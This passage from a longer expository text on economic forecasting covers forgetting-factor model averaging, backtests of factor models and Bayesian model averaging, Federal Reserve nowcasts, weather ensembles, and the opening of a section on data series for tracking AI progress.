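3. When the value arrives, multiply each weight by the probability density that its model gave to that value, and rescale again.

Evidence from j periods ago gets α^j times the weight it would have in ordinary BMA, where α is the forgetting factor. If α is 0.95, the multiplier is 0.36 for an observation 20 periods old and 0.05 for one 60 periods old. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary BMA, and setting it to 0 gives all models equal weight in every forecast.

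Forgetting prevents one model from taking all the weight. In the earlier example of two models, the better one gained 0.05 log-likelihood units per observation, so after 120 observations its odds under BMA were 400 to 1. With α = 0.95, the gains add up to at most 0.05 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.95, which gives odds of 2.6 to 1 and a weight of 0.72. With α = 0.99, the odds level off at about 140 to 1, so the method behaves almost like BMA.

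These odds hold when the advantage is the same in every period. If the two models have normal errors with a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their log scores has a standard deviation of about 0.87 per period. With α = 0.95, the log odds then vary around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the better model's weight can easily move between 0.16 and 0.97. It falls below one half more than a third of the time. Because chance alone produces shifts of this size, a shift in the weights from one model to another doesn't show that the economy has changed.

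Raftery and colleagues use a second forgetting factor, usually called λ, for the coefficients inside each model. When λ is 0.95, a mean estimated this way is about as precise as the plain average of the latest 39 observations. This lets coefficients drift without a separate model of the drift, but the forecaster has to fit every model in every period. That is easy with ten candidate predictors, but with 100 the forecaster would have to search among the models or compress the predictors first.

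Neither factor makes much difference with a short series. With ten yearly observations, a forgetting factor of 0.95 still gives the oldest observation 63% of the weight of the newest. A factor of 0.7 would reduce this to 4%, but the estimated mean would then be no more precise than an average of about six observations.

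## Backtests on decades of economic data

US economic data provide the longest test of these methods, because researchers can simulate decades of forecasts and compare them with what happened. Backtests that start in 1970 found large gains in accuracy from diffusion indexes. After 1985 the gains are small for most series, and averaging over many models adds little to a forecast from a few factors.

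### 215 monthly series, 1970–1998

Stock and Watson's 2002 backtest covered four measures of real activity and four of prices. The table gives the mean squared errors of forecasts 12 months ahead, relative to those of an autoregression. The forecasts in the third column use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to set the number of factors and lags at every date. Those in the last two columns always use one or two factors.

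| Series | Leading indicators | Factors chosen by BIC | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| Personal income | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
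| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Producer prices | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For industrial production, a relative mean squared error of 0.57 means the typical error in forecasting a year's growth fell from 4.9 percentage points to 3.7. Forecasts with two factors achieved most of the gain for real activity, and for employment they were more accurate than forecasts from models selected using the BIC.

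Using one factor barely improved forecasts of real activity, even though the first factor mainly follows output and employment. When Stock and Watson forecast from this factor alone, without past values of the target, they did about as well as the autoregression, so this factor and those past values probably contain much the same information. Adding the second factor improved the forecasts.

Price forecasts, by contrast, needed only one factor, but they also needed past inflation. Without past inflation, their mean squared error was 1.3 to 2.4 times the autoregression's.

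The factor forecasts' advantage over leading indicators grew with the horizon. Six months ahead, the two methods had nearly equal relative mean squared errors for industrial production (0.69 and 0.70), and the leading indicators were better for employment (0.75 against 0.94). Two years ahead, the leading indicators did worse than the autoregression on all four measures of activity, while the factor forecasts had relative mean squared errors of 0.57 to 0.82.

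These figures are less certain than they look. The backtest included 336 forecasts of 12-month growth for each series, but consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 months, so the evidence amounts to 28 separate years with five recessions. The 0.57 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.27. The 0.91 for employment has a standard error of 0.13, so it is consistent with no gain.

### Averaging over components

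Koop and Potter forecast quarterly GDP growth and the change in inflation from 1970 to 2000. Their table gives root mean squared errors relative to those of an autoregression with two lags. The figures below use g = T, in the usual convention.

| Method | GDP, 1 quarter | GDP, 4 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter | Inflation, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading components only | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
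| Best single set of components | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| BMA, minor components excluded | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| BMA, every component equally likely | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

Most of the improvement came from the factors, although Koop and Potter call those gains small and the gains from averaging appreciable by comparison. One quarter ahead, forecasts from the leading components had 5% to 6% less error than the autoregression for GDP and 6% to 11% less for inflation, depending on g. BMA reduced the error by another 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points for GDP and 1.0 to 2.7 for inflation. It beat the single best set of components by slightly more, up to 3.3 points.

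The last row shows how much a poorly chosen prior can harm forecasts. When the prior made every component equally likely, BMA used about 48 components on average for forecasts one quarter ahead, and its forecast ranges were far too narrow. Intervals of two standard deviations on each side should contain the outcome about 95% of the time, but they contained GDP growth only 58% of the time one quarter ahead and 33% of the time four quarters ahead. With minor components excluded, the figures were 96% and 92%.

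No method beat the autoregression by much at four or eight quarters. Koop and Potter say this is because the relations between the series change and a series' own past already contains most of the useful information. Their task was also harder than Stock and Watson's, because their four-quarter forecast is of growth in the fourth quarter alone, while Stock and Watson forecast average growth over the whole year, including the months just ahead. Koop and Potter also gave the autoregression the number of lags that turned out to forecast best, which slightly favours the benchmark.

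In *On the Selection of Common Factors for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Giovannelli and Proietti (2014) tested whether minor components improve forecasts. They extracted components from 121 quarterly series and kept those significantly related to the target, after correcting for the number of tests. Minor components improved the forecasts for only one of the eight variables, real personal income. Dropping some of the leading components sometimes improved the forecasts considerably.

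### Why the gains shrank after 1985

Stock and Watson's 2012 study forecast 143 quarterly series from 1985 to 2008, using the latest 100 quarters at each date. The benchmark is a forecast from the first five principal components. The table gives the median root mean squared error of two other methods relative to the benchmark, so values above 1 mean that the benchmark did better.

| Group of series | Autoregression, 1 quarter | BMA, 1 quarter | Autoregression, 4 quarters | BMA, 4 quarters |
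|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 143 series | 1.007 | 1.014 | 0.980 | 1.014 |
| Unemployment rates | 1.138 | 0.995 | 1.218 | 1.056 |
| GDP and its components | 1.029 | 1.032 | 0.981 | 1.033 |
| Industrial production | 1.028 | 1.031 | 0.953 | 1.008 |
| Employment | 1.022 | 1.033 | 0.978 | 1.022 |
| Inventories and orders | 1.020 | 0.920 | 0.932 | 1.021 |
| Prices | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.973 | 0.991 |
| Housing | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.992 |
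| Exchange rates | 0.992 | 1.003 | 0.974 | 1.018 |

The factors had a lower error than the autoregression for 85 of the 143 series one quarter ahead, but for only 53 a year ahead. Unemployment was the only group with a large gain at both horizons. BMA beat the autoregression for 51 series one quarter ahead and 39 a year ahead. It was still the best of the four shrinkage methods in the study, and for a few series it was clearly better than five factors. For 5% of the series, it lowered the root mean squared error of year-ahead forecasts by at least 10%.

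The rolling backtest may be slightly unfair to BMA, because each forecast had only 100 quarters of data to estimate the prior's settings from. Stock and Watson also scored the methods by cross-validation, which predicts each quarter from data on both sides of it. Cross-validation slightly favours BMA, and under it the shrinkage methods' median errors were just below those of the five-factor forecast. Stock and Watson conclude that the true ratio of these errors is close to 1.

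The factors did much better in earlier decades. In cross-validation over 1960–2008, five factors beat the autoregression for more than 75% of the series one quarter ahead, compared with about half for 1985–2008. Stock and Watson cite research showing that the series became less predictable in the mid-1980s, when US economic volatility also fell (the Great Moderation). Lower volatility doesn't by itself change the relative error, because it can shrink both methods' errors in the same proportion.

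A small fall in predictability can remove most of the gain from using factors. Suppose the factors predict a part of y that its own past can't, and this part has half the variance of the noise. Estimating five coefficients from 100 quarters adds about 5% to the mean squared error, so the mean squared error relative to a forecast from y's own past is 1.05/1.5 = 0.70. If the predictable part falls to a tenth of the noise variance, the ratio is 1.05/1.1 = 0.95. At a twentieth, it is 1.05/1.05 = 1, so the factors give no gain.

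Old data may have contributed. Even a 100-quarter window ending in 2008 starts in 1983, so every forecast in the rolling backtest used some data from before the change. But cross-validation over 1985–2008 gave much the same result as the rolling backtest, so outdated coefficients are probably not the main cause.

Sandra Eickmeier and Christina Ziegler's 2008 meta-analysis of factor forecasts of output and inflation also found mixed performance in other countries and periods. Stock and Watson give this as one reason for their 2012 comparison. Factor models in the meta-analysis tended to beat small models but did slightly worse than pooled forecasts.

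### BMA against equal weights

An equally weighted average of many small regressions, each using one predictor and past inflation, had forecast US inflation consistently well. Wright (2009), in *Forecasting US inflation by Bayesian model averaging*, weighted the regressions by their posterior probabilities instead and found that the forecasts were generally more accurate. In the 2003 working paper, both averages also beat an autoregression by a wide margin.

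The result doesn't carry over to GDP. *Financial-cycle ratios and multi-year predictions of GDP* (Moramarco, 2021) also averaged models with one predictor each, using BIC-based weights that approximate BMA. One year ahead, BMA weights gave a mean squared error 0.95 times that of an autoregression, and equal weights gave 0.93 times. At three and five years, the errors of both averages were within 1% of the autoregression's. Estimated weights therefore have no dependable advantage over equal weights here, as the forecast combination puzzle would suggest.

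Exchange rates are a harder test. Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 1983 that economic models couldn't beat a random walk, which predicts no change. Wright (2003), in *Bayesian Model Averaging and Exchange Rate Forecasts*, wrote that nobody had really overturned this result, and compared BMA with the same benchmark. BMA did better for some currencies and horizons and never much worse, largely because its forecasts stayed close to no change. Shrinking forecasts this strongly is sensible when predictors are weak, but it limits possible gains as well as losses.

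### Do a few predictors matter, or many?

A model is sparse if only a few predictors have nonzero coefficients, and dense if many predictors each contribute a little. Diffusion indexes are dense because every series has some weight in every principal component. BMA can be either, depending on its prior and the data.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, used a prior with one setting for how likely each predictor is to enter the model and another for how strongly to shrink the coefficients of those that do. They estimated both settings from the data, because fixing either in advance could have determined whether the result was sparse. In applications from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance, the posterior usually spread over a wide set of models, often with many predictors, instead of concentrating on one sparse model. In the 2017 version of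 the paper, a clearer pattern of sparsity appeared only when the prior strongly favoured very small models. They called sparsity an illusion because a method that always selects a few predictors will produce a sparse model whether or not the data support one.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) counts five of the six applications as not sparse, but argues that this finding is sensitive to the prior. The objection is plausible, since a vaguer prior on the coefficients favours small models in BMA. A few hundred observations may be too few to determine how many predictors matter without relying on the prior.

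Forecasting tests haven't produced a general winner either:

- Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, found that the better prior, sparse or dense, varied across US series and periods. Dynamic model averaging could combine the strengths of both.
- *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) describes the evidence for sparsity in a widely used US panel as mixed. It argues that setting some coefficients to zero can improve forecasts even when there is little sign of sparsity.
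- *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* (2019) forecast fixed investment from more than 2,000 series. Several versions of the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, significantly beat factor models. Most of the difference came from 2008 to 2014, when the factor models did badly.

The choice matters less for forecasting than for interpretation, because correlated predictors can replace one another. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a related result from 2008, when Christine De Mol, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin showed that ridge forecasts become equivalent to factor forecasts in large panels if the predictors are strongly correlated. Ridge regression keeps every predictor and penalises the sum of squared coefficients.

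Ridge regression multiplies the coefficient on each principal component by d/(d + k), where d is the component's eigenvalue and k is the size of the penalty. In the equal-loading panel of 200 series, the factor's eigenvalue was 40.8 and the others were all 0.8. With k = 4, ridge keeps 91% of the factor's coefficient and only 17% of each of the others. The gap between the eigenvalues widens as the panel grows, so a suitable penalty can keep almost all of the factor's coefficient while removing almost all of the rest.

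De Mol and colleagues also doubted that predictors selected from highly correlated series have a reliable economic meaning, and Stock and Watson agree.

### Machine learning and pretrained models

Many recent comparisons use FRED-MD, a monthly panel of more than 100 US series that Michael McCracken and Serena Ng introduced in 2016. It draws on FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and has a quarterly counterpart called FRED-QD. Before these panels, researchers assembled their own, which made results hard to compare.

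*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) compares econometric methods with pretrained time-series models on 120 FRED-MD series. The pretrained models are neural networks trained on large collections of series from areas such as energy, transport, web traffic and sales. A forecaster gives the network the history of a new series and gets a forecast without estimating anything.

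The econometric methods included a factor model and a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which predicts each series from past values of all the series and uses a prior to shrink the coefficients. The two methods that allowed nonlinear relations were a small neural network and Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up many simple decision trees. The table shows the median root mean squared error for 1985–2019, relative to an autoregression with one lag.

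| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained, Amazon) | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.979 |
| Chronos, first version | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Moirai 2.0 (pretrained, Salesforce) | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Small neural network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Moirai, first version | 0.999 | 0.978 | 1.001 |
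| TimesFM (pretrained, Google) | 1.014 | 0.980 | 1.001 |
| BART | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.023 |
| TimeGPT (pretrained, Nixtla) | 1.077 | 1.044 | 1.063 |

Chronos-2 had the lowest median error at every horizon, but no method reduced the typical error by much. A year ahead, the factor model and the BVAR were about as accurate as the autoregression. The first version of Chronos slightly outperformed the factor model, even though it reads one series at a time and so used no information from the other 119. For the typical series in this panel, then, knowing how time series usually behave was at least as useful as the common factor.

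The comparison probably understates what diffusion indexes can do, since this factor model uses only the first factor. In Stock and Watson's 2002 backtest, one factor barely improved forecasts of real activity, while two factors gave most of the gain. However, the benchmark makes the factor model look better, because an autoregression with one lag is easier to beat than the four-lag version in the 2012 study. Part of the factor model's gain may also come from its extra lags of the target.

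The medians also don't show how much results differed between series. Every method in the main comparison had a median relative error below 1 for labour-market series one month ahead, but most did worse than the autoregression on interest and exchange rates. Some pretrained models occasionally produced absurd forecasts. The largest relative error one month ahead was 7.3, from the pretrained model Lag-Llama, compared with a maximum of 1.1 for the factor model.

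A bigger problem is that the pretrained models may have been trained on the outcomes they were forecasting. Their training data includes data from after most of the forecast dates, and several of the training sets include many of the FRED series. TimesFM did best on housing a year ahead, with a median relative error of 0.56, partly because its forecasts followed the collapse of 2007–2009. A model trained in the 2020s could have learned about that collapse from other series, even if its training data contained no housing figures.

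Carriero and colleagues tested how much hindsight can matter by estimating the econometric methods on all the data up to 2022, which gave them an advantage similar to that of the pretrained models. The BVAR and the factor model then beat the autoregression on most series and clearly outperformed Moirai and TimesFM. This test doesn't measure how much the pretrained models gained from hindsight, and it may exaggerate the general effect. The BVAR has 721 coefficients per equation and at most about 750 months of data, so it would fit its own estimation period too well even with strong shrinkage. But the gap between Chronos-2 and the factor model is small enough that leakage could explain all of it.

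Combining the two kinds of model worked better than most of the models did alone. Carriero and colleagues forecast each series with the BVAR, used a pretrained model to forecast the BVAR's remaining errors, and added the two forecasts. With Moirai, the median relative error one month ahead was 0.973, lower than for either model alone, and the worst relative error fell from 1.44 to 1.14. A year ahead, the median was 0.998, so the gain had almost disappeared.

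They attribute the short-run gain to the two kinds of model making nearly unrelated errors, citing a correlation of 0.07 between the relative errors of the BVAR and TimesFM across the 120 series. This shows that the models do well on different series. But a combination usually works because the models' errors on the same series are unrelated from month to month, which this correlation doesn't show.

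### Revised data and hindsight

Backtests usually rely on revised data. The 2002 study did, and so did Moramarco's, which used a 2018 edition of FRED-QD. These backtests also treat a period's figures as available as soon as the period ends, although agencies publish many of them weeks later. A forecaster in 1975 would have received the figures later and in a less accurate form.

The choice of series also involves hindsight. Stock and Watson dropped series with serious problems such as redefinitions, and a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which series agencies would later redefine. FRED-MD dates from 2016, so its choice of series reflects decades of research on which indicators are useful.

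Researchers also choose methods after seeing how they perform. Always using two factors would have been a good rule for forecasting real activity between 1970 and 1998, but Stock and Watson learned this from the backtest. The problem is harder to see when many researchers share the same panel of data. When hundreds of them test methods on the same recessions, some methods will do well by luck, and those are most likely to be published and reused.

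Moramarco tested 262 quarterly indicators, one at a time, as predictors of US GDP growth between 1990 and 2017. Two financial ratios did far better than any method that used all 262. The table gives mean squared errors relative to an autoregression.

| Forecast | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices relative to rents | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Liabilities of unincorporated businesses relative to income | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
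| Large BVAR | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Factor model | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| Equal weights | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| BMA weights | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| International Monetary Fund | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.33 |

A forecaster in 1990 would have had to pick these two ratios out of 262. If each of 262 useless and unrelated indicators had a 1% chance of forecasting this well, there would be a 93% chance that at least one did. The real indicators are correlated, which lowers that figure, and Moramarco found that the ratios also did well outside the financial crisis. But 28 years contain fewer than six separate five-year periods, so luck is hard to rule out. Hindsight also helped the factor model, because Moramarco used whichever number of factors forecast best at each horizon, but the model still did worse than the autoregression at three years.

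The last row comes from forecasts that the International Monetary Fund published at the time. One year ahead, they were more accurate than any of the methods that used the whole panel, even though the fund had no access to later revisions. However, Moramarco took the forecasts from each spring's report and counted the horizon from the end of the previous year, so the fund had a few extra months of information about the year it was forecasting.

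## Forecasts issued in real time

Publishing a forecast before anyone knows the outcome removes the hindsight that affects backtests. Two regional US Federal Reserve banks have published forecasts from factor models this way for years. Because the live records are short, researchers often extend them with reconstructions, which apply a model to the data available at each past date. A reconstruction avoids using revised data, but the model's designers already knew what had happened.

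### The Chicago Fed National Activity Index

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago has published a monthly diffusion index, in Stock and Watson's sense, since 2001. The index is the first principal component of 85 series on production, employment, consumption and housing, and sales and inventories (Chicago Fed 2026). The bank rescales it to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so zero means the economy is growing at its trend rate. When the bank first publishes a month's value, it uses projections for the series that have no figure yet, which are about a third of the total.

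Monthly values are volatile, so the recession signal uses a three-month average. A fall below −0.7 during an expansion means a recession has probably become more likely. In data revised to 2021, the average fell below this threshold in all eight recessions since 1967. It did so one to four months after the official start of seven of them, and 11 months after the start of the other, which began in November 1973. A full evaluation would also count false alarms.

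The real-time record covers fewer recessions. The table compares the dates the index gave at the time with the dates based on revised data and with the official dates, which an NBER committee sets much later.

| Turning point | NBER date | Date from the live index (release) | Date from revised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2001 recession | March 2001 | December 2000 (March 2001) | June 2001 |
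| End of 2001 recession | November 2001 | February 2002 (March 2002) | July 2001 |
| Start of 2007–09 recession | December 2007 | December 2007 (March 2008) | April 2008 |
| End of 2007–09 recession | June 2009 | September 2009 (October 2009) | July 2009 |

The live signal for the 2007–09 recession came eight months before the NBER announced the recession, which is a success. But revisions to the data and the index moved the four dates by two to seven months. With revised data, the signal for the 2001 recession comes three months after the recession began instead of three months before.

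The threshold also involves hindsight. Chicago Fed economists formalised the recession rule in 2002, so only the recessions of 2007–09 and 2020 tested the whole procedure on new data. The bank advises caution when using its thresholds in real time.

Since 2012 the bank has also published a version closer to the original diffusion index. It adds up the weights of the series that contribute positively and subtracts the weights of the rest. If series with 60% of the total weight contribute positively, the result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. On average, this version signals the start and end of recessions slightly sooner.

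### The New York Fed Staff Nowcast

A nowcast is a forecast of the current quarter or one that has just ended. Nowcasts are useful because the US government doesn't publish its first estimate of GDP until about a month after the quarter ends. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York launched its Staff Nowcast in April 2016 and updates it every Friday.

*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, a factor model of 35 series, including GDP. Unlike Stock and Watson's procedure, the model has an equation for how the factors change over time, so it can predict every data release before it arrives. After each release, the nowcast changes by the difference between the reported and predicted values, multiplied by a weight. For example, if the model predicts retail sales growth of 0.5%, reported growth is 0.1%, and the weight is 0.3, the nowcast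 falls by 0.12 percentage points.

The bank archives its final nowcast for each quarter. *Just Released* (2019), a post on its Liberty Street Economics blog, added reconstructed nowcasts for 2002–2015. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) compares both sets with a benchmark forecast, the average of past GDP growth. The table gives mean squared errors for 2002–2019, measured against the government's second estimate of GDP.

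| Weeks before the first GDP estimate | Nowcast, expansions | Past average, expansions | Nowcast, 2007–09 recession | Past average, 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.79 | 2.21 | 22.3 | 28.9 |
| 10 | 2.83 | 2.21 | 7.8 | 28.7 |
| 0 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.2 | 28.7 |

During expansions, the nowcast was less accurate than the past average until the last few weeks, and then only matched it. In the recession, its final error was 92% lower than that of the past average. The recession covered seven of the 72 quarters but accounts for 98% of the final nowcast's total advantage. The nowcasts for those seven quarters are reconstructions, because every quarter nowcast live before 2020 fell in an expansion.

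The score also depends on which GDP figure counts as the outcome. For the last quarter of 2008, the reconstructed nowcast was −3.6% at an annual rate, close to the government's first estimate of −3.8%. Later estimates put the contraction at more than 8%, over twice the nowcast's figure.

### The pandemic

The pandemic was far outside the range of the data used to estimate these models. In August 2020 the Chicago Fed (2020) reported index values of +5.33 for June and +1.18 for July, and a three-month average that rose from −2.78 in June to +3.59 in July. These figures imply an April value of about −17.9, on a scale where the standard deviation is one.

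The Chicago Fed trimmed outliers before estimating the index's weights, then applied the weights to the untrimmed data. The extreme months therefore showed up in the index but had little influence on the weights. Filling in missing values was harder, and the bank changed its method for doing so four times between April and July 2020, ending with an autoregression that allows for occasional extreme errors.

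The New York Fed's live nowcast first became more accurate and then less accurate. In May, its nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 was close to the eventual outcome, but later data pushed it up too far. Siliverstovs's figures imply that its typical error for the first two quarters of 2020 rose from about 5 percentage points 12 weeks before the first GDP estimate to about 13 points in the week of the estimate.

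These two quarters dominate any average that includes them. Over the 72 quarters from 2002 to 2019, the nowcast's mean squared error twelve weeks ahead was 0.83 times that of a forecast equal to the past average. Including the two quarters lowers this ratio to 0.21, even though the nowcast's own error rises, because the error of the past average rises proportionally more.

Extreme outcomes can also make a difference in accuracy harder to establish. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) compares US professional forecasters' nowcasts of nominal GDP with a naive forecast of no growth. Including 2020 made the professionals look more accurate relative to the naive forecast, but standard tests no longer found that they beat it. This can happen because one extreme quarter raises both the mean difference in squared errors and its standard error. If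 that quarter's difference is D and the differences in the other n − 1 quarters are negligible, the mean and its standard error are both about D/n, so the test statistic is about 1 however large D is.

The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because the volatile data made the model hard to estimate. It relaunched the nowcast two years later with several changes:

- The volatility of the factors and of the series-specific noise can change over time.
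- The model can treat a shock as an outlier, with a standard deviation two to five times its usual size. At five times, the variance is 25 times as large, so an extreme figure has much less influence on the nowcast.
- An extra COVID factor is active only from March to September 2020.
- The long-run growth rate can drift, and the factors can affect one another over time.
- The bank publishes probability intervals along with the nowcast.

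Some of these features come from *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity* by Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, whose model allows for extreme shocks and for series that respond at different speeds.

The new model still has trouble with the pandemic. In a reconstruction, its nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 fell to −143.1% at an annual rate in early May, after April employment figures arrived. This is impossible because GDP can't fall by more than 100%. The final nowcast of −36.6% was much closer to the first official estimate of −32.9%, but that estimate was still well outside the 68% interval, which was only 2.8 points wide. For the third quarter, the final nowcast was 24.9%, with an interval 2.7 points wide, and the first estimate was 33.1%.

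Almuzara and colleagues take the reconstruction as evidence that the model is flexible. The final nowcasts partly support this, but the intervals were much too narrow. The COVID factor also relies on hindsight, because nobody in April 2020 could have known to switch it off in September.

Errors stayed large afterwards. The new model's final nowcasts, measured against the first GDP estimate, had a mean squared error of 1.3 for 2006–2019, slightly below the old model's 1.5. From late 2020 to early 2023 the new model's mean squared error was 7.7, so its typical error rose from 1.1 percentage points to 2.8. The first quarter of 2022, when the nowcast was 4.1% and the first estimate was −1.4%, accounts for 39% of the later figure. These figures also come from the reconstruction.

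O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, compared models over 2006–2024 and found that the current model predicts too much growth on average, even excluding the first quarter of 2009 and the middle two quarters of 2020. Their alternative uses factors to forecast six components of GDP, such as consumption and imports, then adds up the forecasts as the national accounts do. This lowered the root mean squared error by about 15%.

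The two models' forecasts diverged in early 2025, when US companies were importing heavily, possibly to stockpile goods before new tariffs. Imports usually rise when the economy is strong, so the standard factor model gives them a positive weight, but the national accounts subtract imports when calculating GDP. On April 18 the standard model's nowcast was 2.6% and the component model's was −3.2%. The government's first estimate, on April 30, was −0.3%. Each model missed by about 2.9 points, and their simple average was almost exactly right, though one quarter is weak evidence for averaging.

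The New York Fed's Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center was still updating the Staff Nowcast in August 2026.

### Can anything beat the average of professional forecasters?

Since 1999 the European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter about growth, unemployment and inflation in the euro area. The forecasters answer before the outcomes are known, but researchers choose the weights for combining their forecasts afterwards, so tests of weighting methods are still backtests.

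In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried combining forecasts with principal components, trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights and Bayesian shrinkage. Few of these methods beat equal weights for growth or unemployment. The evidence for gains was stronger for inflation, but after allowing for the number of methods they had tried, they cautioned against assuming that the gains would last.

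This is another example of the forecast combination puzzle, and having many forecasters makes it worse. With m = 30 forecasters and n = 50 quarters of past errors, the formula given earlier implies that estimating unrestricted weights would raise the mean squared error by 29/20, or 145%. The increase would be larger for year-ahead forecasts because their periods overlap.

Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) are more optimistic. In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, they find that estimated weights are workable even with many forecasters, provided that the weights are positive and add up to one. This restriction is a form of shrinkage. Suppose one forecaster's typical error is 20% larger than another's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. If negative weights are allowed, the best weights are 1.29 on the better forecaster and −0.29 on the other. These weights rely on a small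 difference between two similar forecasts, and a slightly wrong estimate of the correlation changes them a lot. The restriction rules out such weights, but workable weights aren't necessarily more accurate than equal ones.

### Weather forecasts and daily outcomes

Weather forecasters often run several models, or one model from several starting conditions, to get a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Ensembles that disagree more tend to have larger errors, so their spread is informative, but it is usually too narrow. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, proposed a correction:

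1. Correct each forecast for its average bias in the recent past.
2. Put a probability distribution around each corrected forecast to represent its own error.
3. Take a weighted average of these distributions, with weights that reflect how well each forecast has recently done.

The second step shows that the raw spread is too narrow because it leaves out each forecast's own error. Suppose five forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are 10, 11, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. With equal weights, the variance between them is 1.04, a standard deviation of about 1 degree. If each forecast's own error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the total variance is 1.04 + 4 = 5.04, a standard deviation of 2.2 degrees.

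Despite its name, this method sets weights in much the same way as the prediction pools described earlier, so several forecasts can keep substantial weights as more data come in.

Raftery and colleagues tested the method on two-day temperature forecasts for the US Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000, using a five-member ensemble. Its probabilities were much better calibrated than the raw ensemble's, and its root mean squared error was 8% lower than the plain average's. Some of this gain probably came from correcting biases, which a forecaster can also do while weighting the members equally.

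In *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting extend Bayesian model averaging to ensembles in which some members differ only by random changes to their starting conditions. These members get equal weights because there is no reason to expect one to be better than another.

The weather setting has far more outcomes than the economic ones. The last column below shows how much estimating weights for five forecasts would raise the mean squared error, according to the earlier formula.

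| Setting | Scored outcomes | Increase from estimating five weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Fed recession signal | 3 recessions since publication began | Too few to estimate |
| New York Fed nowcast | About 34 live quarters by mid-2026 | 14% |
| European Central Bank survey | About 50 quarters when Genre and colleagues wrote | 9% |
| Weather, 100 stations over 25 days | 2,500 | 0.2% |

The weather figure is too optimistic, because nearby stations tend to have similar errors on the same day. If all 100 stations had identical errors, they would provide only 25 separate outcomes and the increase would be 20%. But a weather forecaster can soon collect more outcomes. In the earlier example of two forecasts whose typical errors differ by 5%, estimated weights needed 287 outcomes to beat equal weights. That takes less than ten months with daily outcomes and 72 years with quarterly ones.

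Frequent outcomes also help when relations change. A weather forecaster can estimate weights from the past few weeks and replace them as the season changes. An economist needs many quarters of data to estimate weights precisely, and some of that data will probably predate a structural break.

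## What data on AI progress there are to forecast from

Nonprofits collect what AI developers disclose about their models and estimate the rest, and outside evaluators test models once they get access. In late 2026 a few developers also began publishing internal records. No statistical agency publishes monthly figures on AI progress, and most of the existing series gain an observation only when a developer finishes or releases a model, so the observations come at irregular intervals.

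The nonprofit Epoch AI keeps databases on the inputs to AI, including training compute, chips, investment and data centres. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2024, Epoch's Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that training compute for the largest models had grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated the same year that the cost of training such models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues found in 2023 that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

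Three other series measure results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a short piece of text) before any later training. OpenAI published its losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's losses (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

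| Series | Source | First year | Frequency | Frontier observations | Latest growth rate | Main measurement problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI | 1950, but few before 2010 | Each model | A few dozen since 2010 | 4–5 times a year (2024 estimate) | Labs rarely disclose it |
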